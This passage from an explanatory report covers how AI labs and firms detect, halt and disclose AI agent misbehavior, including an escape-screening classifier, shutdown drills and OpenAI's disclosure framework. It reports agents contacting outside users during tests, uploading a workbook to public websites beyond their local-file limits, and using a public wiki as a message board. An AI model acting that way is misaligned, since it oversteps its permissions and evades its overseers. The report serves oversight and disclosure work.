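AISI followed much the same order. Within the first hour, it also turned off its staff's access to the most capable models. Over the next hours and days, it reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. It worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted and began checking past tests for similar behavior.

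A program can take the first step faster than a person. The classifier that Anthropic introduced in August blocks certain actions before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts someone. It screens for attempts to leave a test environment, but a mail host could respond the same way when messages bounce or volume jumps. A false alarm would delay replies to customers, so an agent that handles urgent requests needs a person who can take over its inbox.

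### How many companies could do this

Surveys suggest that many companies cannot track how their AI agents use data or shut the agents off quickly, although most of the figures come from firms that sell products to address such problems. SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities and access, commissioned a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals. Only 52% said their company could track and audit the data that its AI agents used or shared. Kiteworks, which sells tools for controlling how companies exchange data, surveyed 225 security and compliance leaders for its 2026 forecast and reported that 60% could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent.

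Both sponsors benefit from worrying results, and agent products have changed a lot since then. The answers could also be too optimistic, because a company that has never tried to stop an agent may overestimate its ability to do so. A drill gives better evidence than a survey. An administrator can have a test agent send a message every minute to a dummy mailbox, ask a colleague to shut it down, and count the messages that arrive after the request.

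### Telling the public

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, sets out a process for disclosing misbehavior by the company's models. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving other organizations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders.

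OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites, although their instructions limited them to local files. The report is useful to other companies because they may have overlooked that a tool for uploading files can also let agents publish them.

The main criticism is that the framework is voluntary. Forlini points out that OpenAI can still keep cases to itself, and that outsiders reported its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board before the company did. OpenAI can also delay releasing details for security or legal reasons. The deadlines don't address late detection, which accounts for much of the delay in the cases published so far.

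Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry has no shared disclosure standard, and that it hopes its approach will inform future rules. However, since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law's definition of such incidents centers on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip in a spam folder would probably not qualify.

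According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called the voluntary disclosure in Anthropic's October report encouraging but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has taken a step toward this for the four security incidents by signing an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks to investigate. METR has access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for cases Anthropic missed, which outsiders can't do from a published report.
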